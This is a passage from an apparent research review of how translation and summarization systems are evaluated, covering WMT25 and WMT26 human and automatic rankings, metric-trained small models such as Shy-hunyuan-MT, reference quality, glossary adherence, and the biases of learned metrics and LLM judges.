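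Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. It is a fine-tuned version of Hunyuan 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Tencent, so it qualified for the constrained track. Its developers fine-tuned it on translations, many of them synthetic, and then used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates several translations of a text, a scorer grades them, and training makes the better-graded ones more likely. The scorers were xCOMET-XXL, a learned metric, and DeepSeek V3 as an LLM judge using a prompt called GEMBA. The automatic ranking used a smaller version of xCOMET and two LLM judges that also had a GEMBA prompt, so three of its five scores were similar to the ones the model was trained to raise.

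The table gives the human ratings. (Some cells are empty because raters did not see that system or because there was no human translation.)

| Direction | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to German | 90.7 | 89.5 | 87.2 | 82.8 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 92.9 | 92.1 | 91.8 | 90.1 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 82.8 | 1.7 | 92.6 |
| English to Chinese | 83.8 | 84.0 | 88.2 | 82.1 |
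| English to Czech | 88.7 | 80.8 | 87.1 | 84.5 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 60.6 | 77.0 | 3.2 | 78.5 |
| English to Estonian | 78.8 | 72.2 | 70.3 | 83.1 |
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 68.0 | 63.2 | 87.5 |
| English to Italian | 79.4 | 79.0 | 78.7 | – |
| English to Japanese | 85.8 | 83.7 | 79.9 | 89.2 |
| English to Maasai | 9.8 | – | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| English to Russian | 83.4 | 76.2 | 80.2 | 70.5 |
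| English to Serbian | 94.2 | 92.5 | 92.2 | 88.7 |
| English to Ukrainian | 90.3 | 87.9 | 88.4 | 87.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. It scored higher than Shy-hunyuan-MT in 13 of these 14 pairs and in one of the two that used a different rating scale. The findings describe Shy-hunyuan-MT's human evaluation results as considerably lower than those of the best systems, but the gap varied by language pair. It was within 3.5 points of Gemini in seven pairs, lost badly in Icelandic and Estonian, and failed completely in Bhojpuri and Egyptian Arabic. Raters also scored it above GPT-4.1 in six of the 15 pairs where they saw both, though some of those margins were tiny. That is a very good result for a model with 7 billion parameters, and it was the best constrained system in ten pairs. The automatic ranking wrongly placed it first, but its metric training had not ruined it.

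Egyptian Arabic is the worst case, where the ranking put Shy-hunyuan-MT first but the raters gave it 3.2 out of 100. Kocmi and colleagues observe that systems asked for Egyptian Arabic tended to write Modern Standard Arabic. A metric that compares only the original and the translation usually has no information about which variety was requested, so it can give a perfect score to a translation in the wrong variety.

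They suggest that the GRPO training may explain the gap between the automatic ranking and the raters' judgments, and they see similar shifts in other systems that used metrics in training or to choose among candidates. Two of the entries were versions of Cohere's Command A, which has 111 billion parameters. The organisers ran the original with plain instructions, and Cohere submitted CommandA-WMT, which had been further trained on preferred and rejected translations. CommandA-WMT also used *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, which generates many candidates and keeps the one that agrees best with the others, usually according to a metric. In the automatic ranking, a lower number is better.

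| Direction | Automatic rank, Command A | Automatic rank, CommandA-WMT | Human score, Command A | Human score, CommandA-WMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

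The automatic rank improved every time. So did the human score in four of the six, usually by two or three points, which suggests that much of the gain was real. But raters preferred the untuned model for German, and for Egyptian Arabic the tuning halved the score while the ranking recorded an improvement. (Raters also saw both versions in Korean and Maasai, where the scores barely differed.)

Metrics other than BLEU can have the same problem. In the model of a score used earlier, a system gets an extra term $s_i$ for resembling whatever the metric rewards. Fine-tuning on references raises that term for BLEU, and training against xCOMET raises it for xCOMET. The small model gains in both cases because it is the one trained on the metric or on something close to it.

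An overlap metric, chrF++, decided the automatic ranking for Bhojpuri and Maasai. For Bhojpuri, it put Gemini first and Shy-hunyuan-MT near the bottom, as the raters did. For Maasai, it put Shy-hunyuan-MT first and Gemini well down the list, whereas the raters put Gemini first. However, no Maasai translation scored 10 out of 100, and systems often wrote Swahili instead, so the Maasai ranking only compares failed translations.

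As with the news summaries, the references were not always good standards for comparison. Human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had them. In English to Russian, the human translation came tenth of 19, behind nine machine systems. But in Icelandic, the human translation beat the best machine system by ten points.

The literalness gap from 2023 may have narrowed or even reversed for some systems. An experienced researcher re-read 40 English–Serbian documents from nine sources and marked passages that departed from the original but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. These passages made up 5.7% of the words from GemTrans, a fine-tuned model with 27 billion parameters, and 4.2% of the words from human translators. The share was about 3.5% for Gemini and Shy-hunyuan-MT, and about 1% or less for the others, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.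 GemTrans ranked in the middle because it also made many grammatical errors. This is one reader and one language, but it suggests that fine-tuned systems are not always the more literal ones.

One weakness of the WMT25 design favoured the metrics, because an automatic ranking chose which systems the human raters saw. They saw only about 18 per language pair, starting with the eight best constrained systems and then the best of the rest. The raters could demote a system that the metrics had overrated, but could not restore one that the metrics had excluded. When Kocmi and colleagues published the preliminary ranking, they warned that it might favour systems that pick their output from many candidates.

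The annotators were not very consistent, which limits what these comparisons can prove. On the paragraphs that every annotator scored, the correlation between two annotators was 0.23 for English–Chinese and 0.36 for English–Russian. Averages over hundreds of paragraphs are more reliable than individual scores, but gaps of a point or two between systems are often within the noise.

### Changes in 2026

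WMT changed its method for WMT26, announcing in its call for entries that people would rate every submission except obviously broken ones and that it would publish no preliminary ranking based on metrics (WMT, 2026). To keep costs down, raters see fewer and fewer translations from a system as its scores fall behind, which WMT calls dynamic sampling. They also judge several translations of the same text together, a method described in *Contrastive ESA* (2026). Systems must now follow instructions about tone, terminology and file format, among other things, and a translation that ignores them counts as wrong. This rule could lower the scores of a small model trained only to translate more than those of a general-purpose model.

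The references changed as well. Many language pairs have none, and according to WMT the references for the rest are machine translations that people have corrected, or that software has selected and reviewed. These are a poor target for BLEU because corrected machine output keeps much of the machine's wording, so a system related to the one that produced the first draft would match more n-grams than a better system from a different family.

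Developers have scored their compact models on the WMT26 test set with LLM judges. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) introduces successors to earlier Hunyuan translation models and compares them with the newest general-purpose models on 20 of the test set's language pairs. It uses two judging methods, both of which give the judge a reference translation. The paper's own method, TransRubric, averages the scores of a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. The other is GEMBA, with an open OpenAI model as the judge.

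| Model | TransRubric | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT3, 1.8 billion parameters | 70.6 | 70.4 |
| Hy-MT3, 7 billion | 81.7 | 79.8 |
| Hy-MT3, 30 billion (3 billion active at a time) | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion, without reasoning | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, without reasoning | 86.9 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, with reasoning | 87.1 | 79.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with reasoning | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with reasoning | 92.6 | 83.5 |

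On these scores, the 7-billion-parameter translator beats a general-purpose model more than four times its size. The strongest general-purpose models mostly score higher than the translator, by margins that depend on the judge. GPT-6.1 Sol leads it by 7.8 points on TransRubric and 1.9 on GEMBA, while Gemini 4 Argon leads it by 5.4 on TransRubric but trails it by 0.6 on GEMBA.

The WMT25 experience is a reason to be careful with such a table. Tencent writes that it wanted an evaluation method that could guide model development as well as measure progress. If the team kept whichever version of Hy-MT3 scored best on TransRubric, the model may have adapted to TransRubric as Shy-hunyuan-MT did to xCOMET. The scores may also be biased in the other direction, because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has the highest TransRubric score, is one of the two TransRubric judges. However, it does nearly as well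 relative to the other models when OpenAI's model is the judge.

Like Tencent, Cohere relies on an LLM judge. In *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on its own cost-saving translation model, Cohere dropped xCOMET and similar metrics because they no longer agreed well with human ratings, and used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge translations without references. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, found the same weakness when they tested learned metrics on the WMT25 human ratings. They had each metric rank eight translations of each paragraph. The best learned metric reached a Kendall's τ of 0.05 for English–Chinese and 0.09 for English–Russian, hardly better than chance, while the best LLM judges reached 0.23 and 0.31. The human annotators agreed so little that no scorer could have come close to 1.

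The Amsterdam team behind that test also switched its entry from a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters in 2025 to general-purpose models in 2026. It used Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 without further training, had each write eight successive drafts, and had Gemini choose the winner in head-to-head comparisons. Such a system has its own advantage when an LLM judge scores it, because an LLM judge has already picked every translation it submits.

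## When is the small model's higher score a real advantage?

Many people who need text for their work would agree with WMT26's rule that a translation is wrong if it ignores the instructions. If a Wisconsin road engineer needs a 37-word incident section and a model writes 150 words, somebody has to cut it. When a job fixes the length, format or vocabulary, meeting those requirements is part of the quality of the text. If a small fine-tuned model meets them and a general-purpose model doesn't, at least some of the small model's lead on BLEU is a real advantage.

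The best argument for the small model is that it follows the task's rules more reliably, and this holds under two conditions. First, the general-purpose model's prompt must include the rules, since exceeding a length limit it was never given isn't a failure to follow instructions. Second, the references must follow the rules too, or BLEU will not give higher scores to outputs that do.

### Requirements, habits and defects

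A feature of a dataset's reference style can be a requirement, a harmless habit, or a defect. An evaluator can find out which by rewriting a few dozen texts without the feature and changing nothing else. People who would use the text then see both versions and the source, without knowing which version is the usual one. If they reject the version without the feature, the feature is a requirement. If they don't care, it is a harmless habit. If they prefer the version without it, it is a defect, and a model that copies it scores higher by writing worse text.

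In a software manual, using the exact term can be a requirement. If a program's German menu has a button called *Einstellungen* (settings) and the manual calls it *Optionen*, users will look for a button that doesn't exist. The word order in the German headlines about the Iran nuclear deal, by contrast, is a harmless habit, since few readers would mind whether *Deutschland* comes first or last.

*Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden et al., 2023) describes a defect in the reference texts for one of its tasks, which was to turn the detailed findings of a radiology report into a short conclusion. Some of the radiologists' own conclusions compare the scan with an earlier one, in phrases such as "not significantly changed from prior". The models received only the findings from the current scan, so they had no basis for this comparison. A model fine-tuned on such conclusions can learn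 to write the phrase anyway, and it gains BLEU points whenever the reference happens to contain it. The test therefore has to include the source findings, because a doctor who saw only the two models' conclusions might well prefer the one that mentions the earlier scan.

Whether the higher score is a real advantage can also depend on who reads the text. A newspaper could use "threw out" instead of "dismissed", but a court's own summary may need the official verb.

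### Following a glossary

Required terminology is easier to measure than most aspects of style, because a program can count how many required terms an output contains. General-purpose models don't always use the required terms, even when the prompt includes the glossary. *Lingua Custodi's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025) tested untuned 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, which used about 40% to 55% of the required terms. Training them with GRPO raised this share without much change in COMETkiwi, the learned metric that uses no reference. These models are small, so the result shows little about how GPT-5 would handle a glossary.

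*GLOSS-MT* (2026) tested whether translation models follow a glossary or just happen to use the same words. The models were for languages with little training data and were fine-tuned to use a glossary that the user can edit. On Bible text, two of them used 95% to 97% of the glossary's terms, compared with 26% to 38% without it. When the researchers replaced every entry, the two models used 95% to 97% of the new terms and kept only about 2% of the old ones. The smallest model, OPUS-MT, used only 70% of the new terms. A model fine-tuned only on a client's past translations would probably fail this test, because it would have learned to use the old terms.

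The fine-tuned models' output matched more of the reference's characters but fewer of its exact word sequences. According to the paper, this is because the dictionary's terms often differ from the words in the reference. So BLEU can penalise a model for doing what the user asked when the references don't follow the same rules.

Counting terms can also mislead. When the Lingua Custodi researchers gave the untuned models a glossary of words picked at random from the text, the models used 77% to 96% of them, because most were ordinary words. A model could also do well by copying every glossary entry into its translation. Cohere noticed this while preparing training data for *North Small Translate*, so for half of the documents it added entries that were related to the topic but did not occur in the text.

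WMT's 2025 terminology task had every system translate with no glossary, with the proper glossary and with a random one. According to *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task* (2025), the task assessed overall quality, correct terms and consistent use of terms. This design can show whether a system that uses more of the required terms translates worse in other respects, which a single BLEU score can't. That trade-off does seem to occur, since WMT reported from that round that general quality and accurate terminology are hard to balance.

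### A fixed format for decisions

Fine-tuning for a format has sometimes made a small model perform as well as a much larger one. In *What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?*, Jansen (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models of five sizes to reason about decisions in a fixed way, using examples generated by Qwen3.5-27B. The models list the options and criteria, weight each criterion, score each option on each criterion, add up the weighted scores and recommend the option with the highest total.

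On 100 test questions, a Gemini judge rated the fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model better than the untuned 9-billion-parameter model 81 times. It rated the small model better than the untuned 27-billion-parameter model 49 times, which is about even. The comparison did not use an overlap metric, so the small model's results did not come from sharing words with a reference.

But the judge may have favored the format over the reasoning. The 4-billion model got all its sums right on 65 of the 100 questions, and the smallest model, at 0.8 billion parameters, did so on only 2. The judge still preferred the fine-tuned 0.8-billion model to its untuned version 98 times, and to the untuned 2-billion model 71 times. Either the judge did not see the sums or it gave them little weight. A manager who wanted this format to check how the model reached its decision would care whether the sums were right.

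### Icelandic court rulings

In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization*, Harðarson, Loftsson and Ólafsson (2025) fine-tuned two models on about 2,000 Icelandic Supreme Court rulings with summaries by lawyers, and lawyers judged the outputs. GPT-SW3 has 1.3 billion parameters and was pretrained mainly on Nordic languages and English, while Llama 2 has 7 billion and was pretrained mostly on English.

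Some versions were trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected summaries. One method, DPO (direct preference optimisation), makes the preferred summary more likely and the rejected one less likely. The other, RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), first trains a separate model to score summaries and then trains the summariser to raise that score.

An attorney ranked the five models' summaries of 25 rulings from 1 (best) to 5 and rated each summary from 1 to 5 for its Icelandic and its legal accuracy. The ROUGE-1 scores come from all 300 test rulings.

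| Model | Parameters | ROUGE-1 | Average rank | Icelandic | Legal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SW3 with DPO | 1.3 billion | 0.338 | 3.68 | 3.24 | 1.96 |
| Llama 2 with DPO | 7 billion | 0.314 | 3.24 | 2.88 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned only | 7 billion | 0.306 | 3.52 | 2.92 | 2.04 |
| GPT-SW3, fine-tuned only | 1.3 billion | 0.283 | 2.36 | 4.04 | 2.68 |
| GPT-SW3 with RLHF | 1.3 billion | 0.269 | 2.20 | 3.96 | 2.56 |
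| Lawyers' summaries | – | – | – | 4.96 | 4.80 |

ROUGE-1 scores and the attorney's ranking put one of the ten pairs of models in the same order, Llama 2 with and without DPO. The model with the highest ROUGE score came last in the attorney's ranking, and the two with the lowest scores took the top two places. Two other legal experts ranked the summaries of five of these rulings. Their average ranking had the same top three models, in the same order, as the attorney's ranking for those five.

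The small model, GPT-SW3, had a real advantage here. The attorney thought it wrote better Icelandic than Llama 2 in every version, presumably because it had learned from Nordic text. But without DPO, its ROUGE-1 score was lower than Llama 2's, so that score didn't reflect the advantage.

It is harder to explain why ROUGE was misleading for the versions of GPT-SW3, since they were all trained on the same references. Harðarson and colleagues suspect that DPO made the model overfit. The DPO version was the only model to get full marks for legal accuracy on any summary, but it often got 1 or 2. The researchers had also used ROUGE to choose how long to train, and had used the model with the best ROUGE score to generate summaries for the preference training.

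All five models were fine-tuned, so the study does not show how lawyers would have ranked GPT-5's summaries. None of the five was good enough to use. They sometimes gave two contradictory outcomes for a case or mixed up which side had appealed, and such mistakes can lower ROUGE as little as replacing "days" with "weeks" did in the court sentence.

### Medical dialogue and clinical summaries

In *When Metrics Disagree*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to answer patients' questions and compared it with the original model. Both models have 7 billion parameters, so size can't explain any difference between them. On 84 dialogues, fine-tuning raised BLEU from 0.0033 to 0.0216 and ROUGE-1 from 0.182 to 0.221. GPT-4 also rated both models' answers to 20 questions on a scale of 1 to 5.

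| GPT-4's average rating | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.80 | 2.65 | 0.69 |
| Comprehensiveness | 3.55 | 3.30 | 0.40 |
| Helpfulness | 3.25 | 3.15 | 0.76 |
| Relevance | 2.75 | 2.60 | 0.69 |

GPT-4 slightly favoured the untuned model on all four scales, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Sun and colleagues call this a profound disagreement between the metrics and the judge, which is too strong a claim to base on 20 questions. If the p-value for accuracy comes from an ordinary t-test, the margin of error is about 0.75 points, so the fine-tuned model could be anywhere from 0.6 points better than the untuned one to 0.9 points worse. The ratings therefore don't rule out an improvement in quality.

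The BLEU result is weak as well. The paper reports a 549% increase, but the final score is only about 2 out of 100. ChatGPT wrote the references, although the abstract calls the training data authentic conversations. The score therefore shows that fine-tuning moved Llama 2 slightly closer to ChatGPT's wording. No doctor judged either model's answers.

Van Veen and colleagues compared eight models on summarizing radiology reports, patients' questions, hospital progress notes and conversations between doctors and patients. The best freely available model was usually FLAN-T5, which has 2.7 billion parameters and was fine-tuned for each task. It scored very well on BLEU but worse on metrics that compare meaning or medical concepts. Doctors took part in the study, but they never saw FLAN-T5's summaries. GPT-4 did best overall when its prompt contained as many similar examples as would fit, which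 also showed it the reference style.

Fine-tuned FLAN-T5 scored higher than the larger Llama 2 on radiology reports, which are formulaic, but lower on patients' questions and progress notes, which are more varied. This fits the idea that small models do best where the format is fixed, although the comparison relies on automatic metrics. FLAN-T5's input limit of 512 tokens may also have lowered its score on the progress notes, which average about 1,000 tokens.

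Van Veen and colleagues then asked ten physicians to compare GPT-4's summaries with those by human experts, without knowing which was which. The physicians preferred GPT-4's summary in 36% of the comparisons and the human one in 19%, and found them equal in 45%. GPT-4's summaries were also more concise than the human ones on the two tasks whose prompts gave a numerical length limit, such as "15 words or less" for patients' questions. On radiology reports, where the prompt asked only for "minimal text", they were about as concise. A general-purpose model may therefore miss the expected length partly because of its prompt.

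In Van Veen and colleagues' study, BLEU correlated at only about 0.2 with how strongly physicians preferred one summary over the other, whether they favoured GPT-4's or the human one. BLEU measured how much wording the two summaries shared, so the low correlation means that it is a poor guide to whether a difference in wording matters to a doctor. The correlation doesn't show how often BLEU would pick the better of two models.

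In *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (2025), Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues review 30 studies and question whether Van Veen and colleagues' design supports the claim that models outperform experts. Of the 30 studies, ten used only automatic metrics, half used a database of intensive care records from a single American hospital, and only two tested a model on data from outside its own dataset. The studies therefore give little evidence of how well a model fine-tuned on one hospital's reports would do at another.

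The best human evidence for small fine-tuned models still comes from translation, in the ratings of Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25.

### Training a model to raise its BLEU

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) got good results by training a model to raise its BLEU score. This suggests that BLEU rewards more than surface wording, since training on wording alone should not make a model much more useful.

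They first checked how often BLEU agreed with people on 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. Other language models wrote the reference answers. With five references per prompt, the answer with the higher BLEU was the one the user had preferred 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the user's choice 65.1% of the time. A *reward model* with 27 billion parameters, trained on human preferences to score answers, did slightly better than BLEU, at 75.6% or 77.6% (the paper gives both figures).

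The result depended heavily on which model wrote the references. A single reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave over 72% agreement, while one by a Qwen model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9%, worse than always picking the longer answer. References by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, reached only 69.5%, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers. BLEU also did badly on mathematics, where the same correct answer can be written in many ways.

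Chang and colleagues used the answers in an existing dataset, Tulu 3, as references for training. People wrote 45.2% of the references in the pool of prompts, and language models wrote the rest. They trained the models with GRPO, using BLEU as the scorer. The table gives average scores on four tests of instruction following, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
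|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 29.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the references | 40.0 | 33.2 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 45.9 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 32.2 |

Training with BLEU worked about as well as training with the reward model. Two of the paper's co-authors, who had not seen any outputs beforehand, also compared the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 120 prompts. One judged the BLEU version at least as good in 67.5% of cases, the other in 52.5%. When the references are good, then, a model can learn more than phrasing by imitating them, which supports the case for small fine-tuned models.

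However, this doesn't make BLEU a fair way to compare a fine-tuned model with a general-purpose one. Training only used BLEU to compare eight answers from the same model to the same prompt. GRPO uses the differences within that group, so any advantage that all eight answers share, such as a habit learned from the references, cancels out. It doesn't cancel out when BLEU is used to compare two different models. Chang and colleagues relied on a language model and human readers, rather than BLEU, to decide whether the training had worked.

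The Chatbot Arena test did compare different models, and BLEU performed fairly well. But Chang and colleagues had the references written specially for this test, so none of the competing models had been fine-tuned on them. A model trained on thousands of Claude's answers would have had the same advantage that a fine-tuned model has on its own dataset.

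## Do better references, learned metrics or LLM judges fix the problem?

One way to fix an overlap score is to get new references, as Chang and colleagues did for their test. Researchers have also replaced overlap counting, first with neural models trained on human ratings and then with large language models that judge the texts. Each of these changes can reduce the fine-tuned model's unfair advantage, but some unfairly favor the general-purpose model.

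### Better references

*BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020), by Markus Freitag and two colleagues at Google, attributes part of the problem to the references. Human translators tend to stay close to the wording and sentence structure of the original, producing what linguists call *translationese*, so a typical reference may look more like a literal machine translation than like a good free one. Freitag and colleagues asked linguists to paraphrase existing references as much as they could without changing the meaning. With the paraphrases as references, BLEU agreed better with human ratings of the systems in WMT's 2019 English–German competition. Agreement also improved for types of system that BLEU had underrated, such as those in which a second model rewrites the translation to sound more natural. Giving BLEU several ordinary references didn't help with high-quality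 systems, presumably because a literal translation can still match the most literal reference.

Paraphrasing the references should also remove much of what a fine-tuned model gains from a dataset's phrasing. BRIO, for example, would lose many of its matching phrases if someone paraphrased the newspaper bullet points it learned from. It would still benefit from writing at the right length and choosing the same facts as the newspaper. Paraphrasing also doesn't make the score sensitive to whether the output is true, as the second reference for the court sentence showed.

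The organisers of WMT's 2023 metrics task found that the references for some language pairs were bad, and tried building substitutes from the machine translations that human raters had scored highest. This method requires human ratings, so it doesn't help someone who wants a score in place of such ratings.

Many newer metrics need no reference, but *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) concluded that references still help. Metrics that use a reference, including some that only compare strings, were among the best at matching human judgments that year.

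The latest idea is to have machines write the references. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) built *pseudo-references* for the ten WMT26 language pairs that had no human reference and for six others. Seven models translated 3,277 documents with up to five prompts each, for 26 combinations of model and prompt. Learned metrics that need no reference then scored every translation, and a program picked one per document. To test these references, the paper scored the WMT26 entries with chrF, the character-based overlap metric. On 1,363 passages that also had a human translation written from scratch, the chrF ranking of 30 systems agreed with human ratings at a Kendall's τ of 0.83 with the pseudo-references and 0.82 with the human translations.

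By that measure, the machine-made references were as good as the human ones. Even so, a ranking with a τ of 0.83 can badly misplace one system. GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of the machine-made references, had the highest chrF of any system, 64.0, but came eighth in the human ratings.

Here the general-purpose model is overrated, because it has the advantage that a fine-tuned model usually has on its own dataset. This may explain only part of GPT-5.5's first place, since other models wrote most of the references. But a team that uses references written by GPT-5.5 to compare it with a small model reverses the original error and favors GPT-5.5.

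### Embedding and learned metrics

BERTScore, published in 2019, replaces exact matches with similarity of meaning. A language model turns each word into a *vector*, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context, and words with similar uses get similar vectors. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way. BERTScore pairs each of the output's $m$ words with the most similar of the reference's $n$ words, does the same in the other direction, and combines the two averages into an F1 score:

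$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j \cos(x_i, y_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_i \cos(x_i, y_j)$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of an output word and $y_j$ that of a reference word. "Rejected" gets most of the credit for "dismissed", but "weeks" also gets most of the credit for "days", because people use the two words in similar contexts. Suppose that a good synonym scores 0.85 and "weeks" scores 0.9 (both invented figures). A 12-word sentence that copies the reference except for "weeks" then scores 0.99, while a true one that replaces six words with synonyms scores 0.93. The gap is much smaller than BLEU's, but the false sentence still scores higher. No wording can score higher than the reference's own, so every departure from it lowers the score.

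COMET, which dates from 2020, is trained to predict the scores people gave to a large number of past translations. A multilingual language model turns the original, the translation and the reference into one vector each, and a smaller network computes a score from these vectors and the differences between them. Because COMET doesn't count matching words, it can learn to give a good free translation a high score.

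A learned metric can also learn to reward closeness to the reference, because in past competitions a translation close to the reference was usually good. This may be one reason GPT's translations in 2023 did relatively better on COMETkiwi, which uses no reference, than on COMET-22. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also cites research showing that metrics trained mainly on machine translations often score human ones lower, since people vary their wording and sentence structure more.

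Zhang and colleagues also found a bias against long texts. They took error-free translations and scored the first segment of each document, then the first two, and so on up to five. Since each added segment was correct, the score should have stayed the same. MetricX-24, Google's learned metric, scored the five-segment passages 4 to 8 points lower out of 100 than the single segments, depending on the language. They traced the drop to the metric's training data, which contained few long translations without errors. When they corrected for length in training, it went away.

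### Choosing outputs by a learned metric

A learned metric becomes less reliable when developers use it to train a system or choose its outputs, as the Shy-hunyuan-MT ranking showed. If a metric's score is quality plus some error, the best-scoring of 26 translations will tend to have a large error in its favour as well as good quality.

In the first version of the pseudo-reference project, the program chose 154 documents that a language identifier labelled as the wrong language, though about nine of those labels were mistaken. Of the 198 documents meant for translation into Kazakh, 54 came out in another language, nearly always Russian. The metrics had scored fluent Russian above correct Kazakh. After Kanojia and colleagues subtracted points for the wrong language, all the final choices were in the right one.

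The second problem appeared only when people rated the translations the program had chosen. Those by leading general-purpose models scored within two points out of 100 of the strongest WMT26 systems, while those by open models specialised in translation scored 14 to 17 points below the same systems. The documents in the two groups were about equally hard, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's own entry scored 82.8 on one group and 82.5 on the other.

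MetricX, which determined most of these choices, had therefore badly overrated the specialised models, which include TranslateGemma (27 billion parameters) and Tencent's HY-MT1.5 (7 billion). Kanojia and colleagues warn that such systems may have been tuned on the same kind of metric. If so, their scores rose for the same reason as Shy-hunyuan-MT's.

### How LLM judges work

The simplest way to use an LLM as a judge is to prompt it for a rating. *AGORA (2026)* gives a prompt for rating summaries that names a quality, such as coherence or relevance, and asks for a number from 1 to 5. The prompt includes the article only when the quality is consistency or relevance, so a judge rating fluency or coherence cannot check the summary's facts against the article.

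In *pairwise* judging, an LLM is shown two outputs and chooses the better one. *FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits this choice into faithfulness, fluency and consistency of style. The translation that wins on more of the three is chosen, and ties are broken first by faithfulness. Three annotators compared pairs of Chinese translations of English and Russian sentences, and their majority vote served as the right answer. Where the annotators had a preference, DeepSeek-R1 judging this way agreed with them on 65.3% of the pairs from English and 70.1% from Russian. Agreement was 64.3% and 66.7% when DeepSeek-R1 gave a single overall verdict, and 61.6% and 67.1% for MetricX-24.

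An LLM judge can also mark errors, as a professional reviser would. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges against expert linguists' verdicts on 300 pairs of English–Russian translations.

| Who or what chose the better translation | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Another expert | 75.3% |
| Bilingual raters without translation training | 65.0–68.0% |
| Three models, with a fourth step that merges their findings | 69.3% |
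| One model, with a carefully designed prompt | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with GEMBA-MQM, a widely used prompt | 58.7% |
| xCOMET-XXL, a learned metric | 58.3% |

The best LLM judges did about as well as bilingual non-experts, at roughly a twentieth of an expert's cost. Changing the prompt made a difference of more than eight points, so knowing which model was used isn't enough to tell how far to trust its judgments.

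LLM judges are also more consistent than people. In *Hy-MT3*, ten annotators' scores for the same translation typically varied by 15.6 points out of 100, while ten runs of Tencent's judging method varied by 3.3. But a judge can be consistent and still be wrong, for example if it always favours the same kind of text.

### Results from WMT26

WMT tests the evaluators in a separate task. *Hy-MT3* reprints some of the 2026 results, which cover eight language pairs. The first column shows how well the differences between an evaluator's scores for translations of the same text correlate with the differences between the human scores. The second shows how well the evaluator ranks whole systems.

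| Evaluator | Uses a reference | Single translations | Whole systems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | No | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | No | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| BLEU, counted on word pieces | Yes | 0.566 | 0.885 | 0.725 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | No | 0.510 | 0.884 | 0.697 |
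| xCOMET-XXL | Yes | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.677 |
| COMETkiwi | No | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

The newest judges have a clear lead in scoring single translations and a smaller one in ranking whole systems. Surprisingly, BLEU and chrF rank the systems better than every learned metric in the table. Developers now train and select their systems with metrics like COMET, which may have made those metrics less informative about the results. WMT had also planned to use corrected or selected machine translations as references, which may have favored BLEU and chrF.

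The organisers' report is subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". This is useful for comparing a small model with GPT or Gemini, since a small open judge need not belong to either family. But Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, show that a small judge can have the same weakness as a small summariser. They fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters on 100,000 scored answers. One model's correlation with the correct scores in English rose from 0.526 to 0.836, and such judges performed about as well as proprietary models.

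However, the test was made the same way as the training data. GPT-4o had written each answer to deserve a given score, and that score counted as correct. On a second test, where people had given the scores, large judges without fine-tuning did better, and fine-tuning made some large models worse.

### Order, length and family

Changing the order of two outputs can change an LLM judge's verdict. In Gao and colleagues' test, seven judges changed about a third of their verdicts on individual criteria when the two translations were swapped. DeepSeek-R1's overall agreement with people was nearly the same in both orders (65.3% and 65.9%) because many of these changes cancelled out. An evaluator can run every comparison in both orders so that neither system gains from its position.

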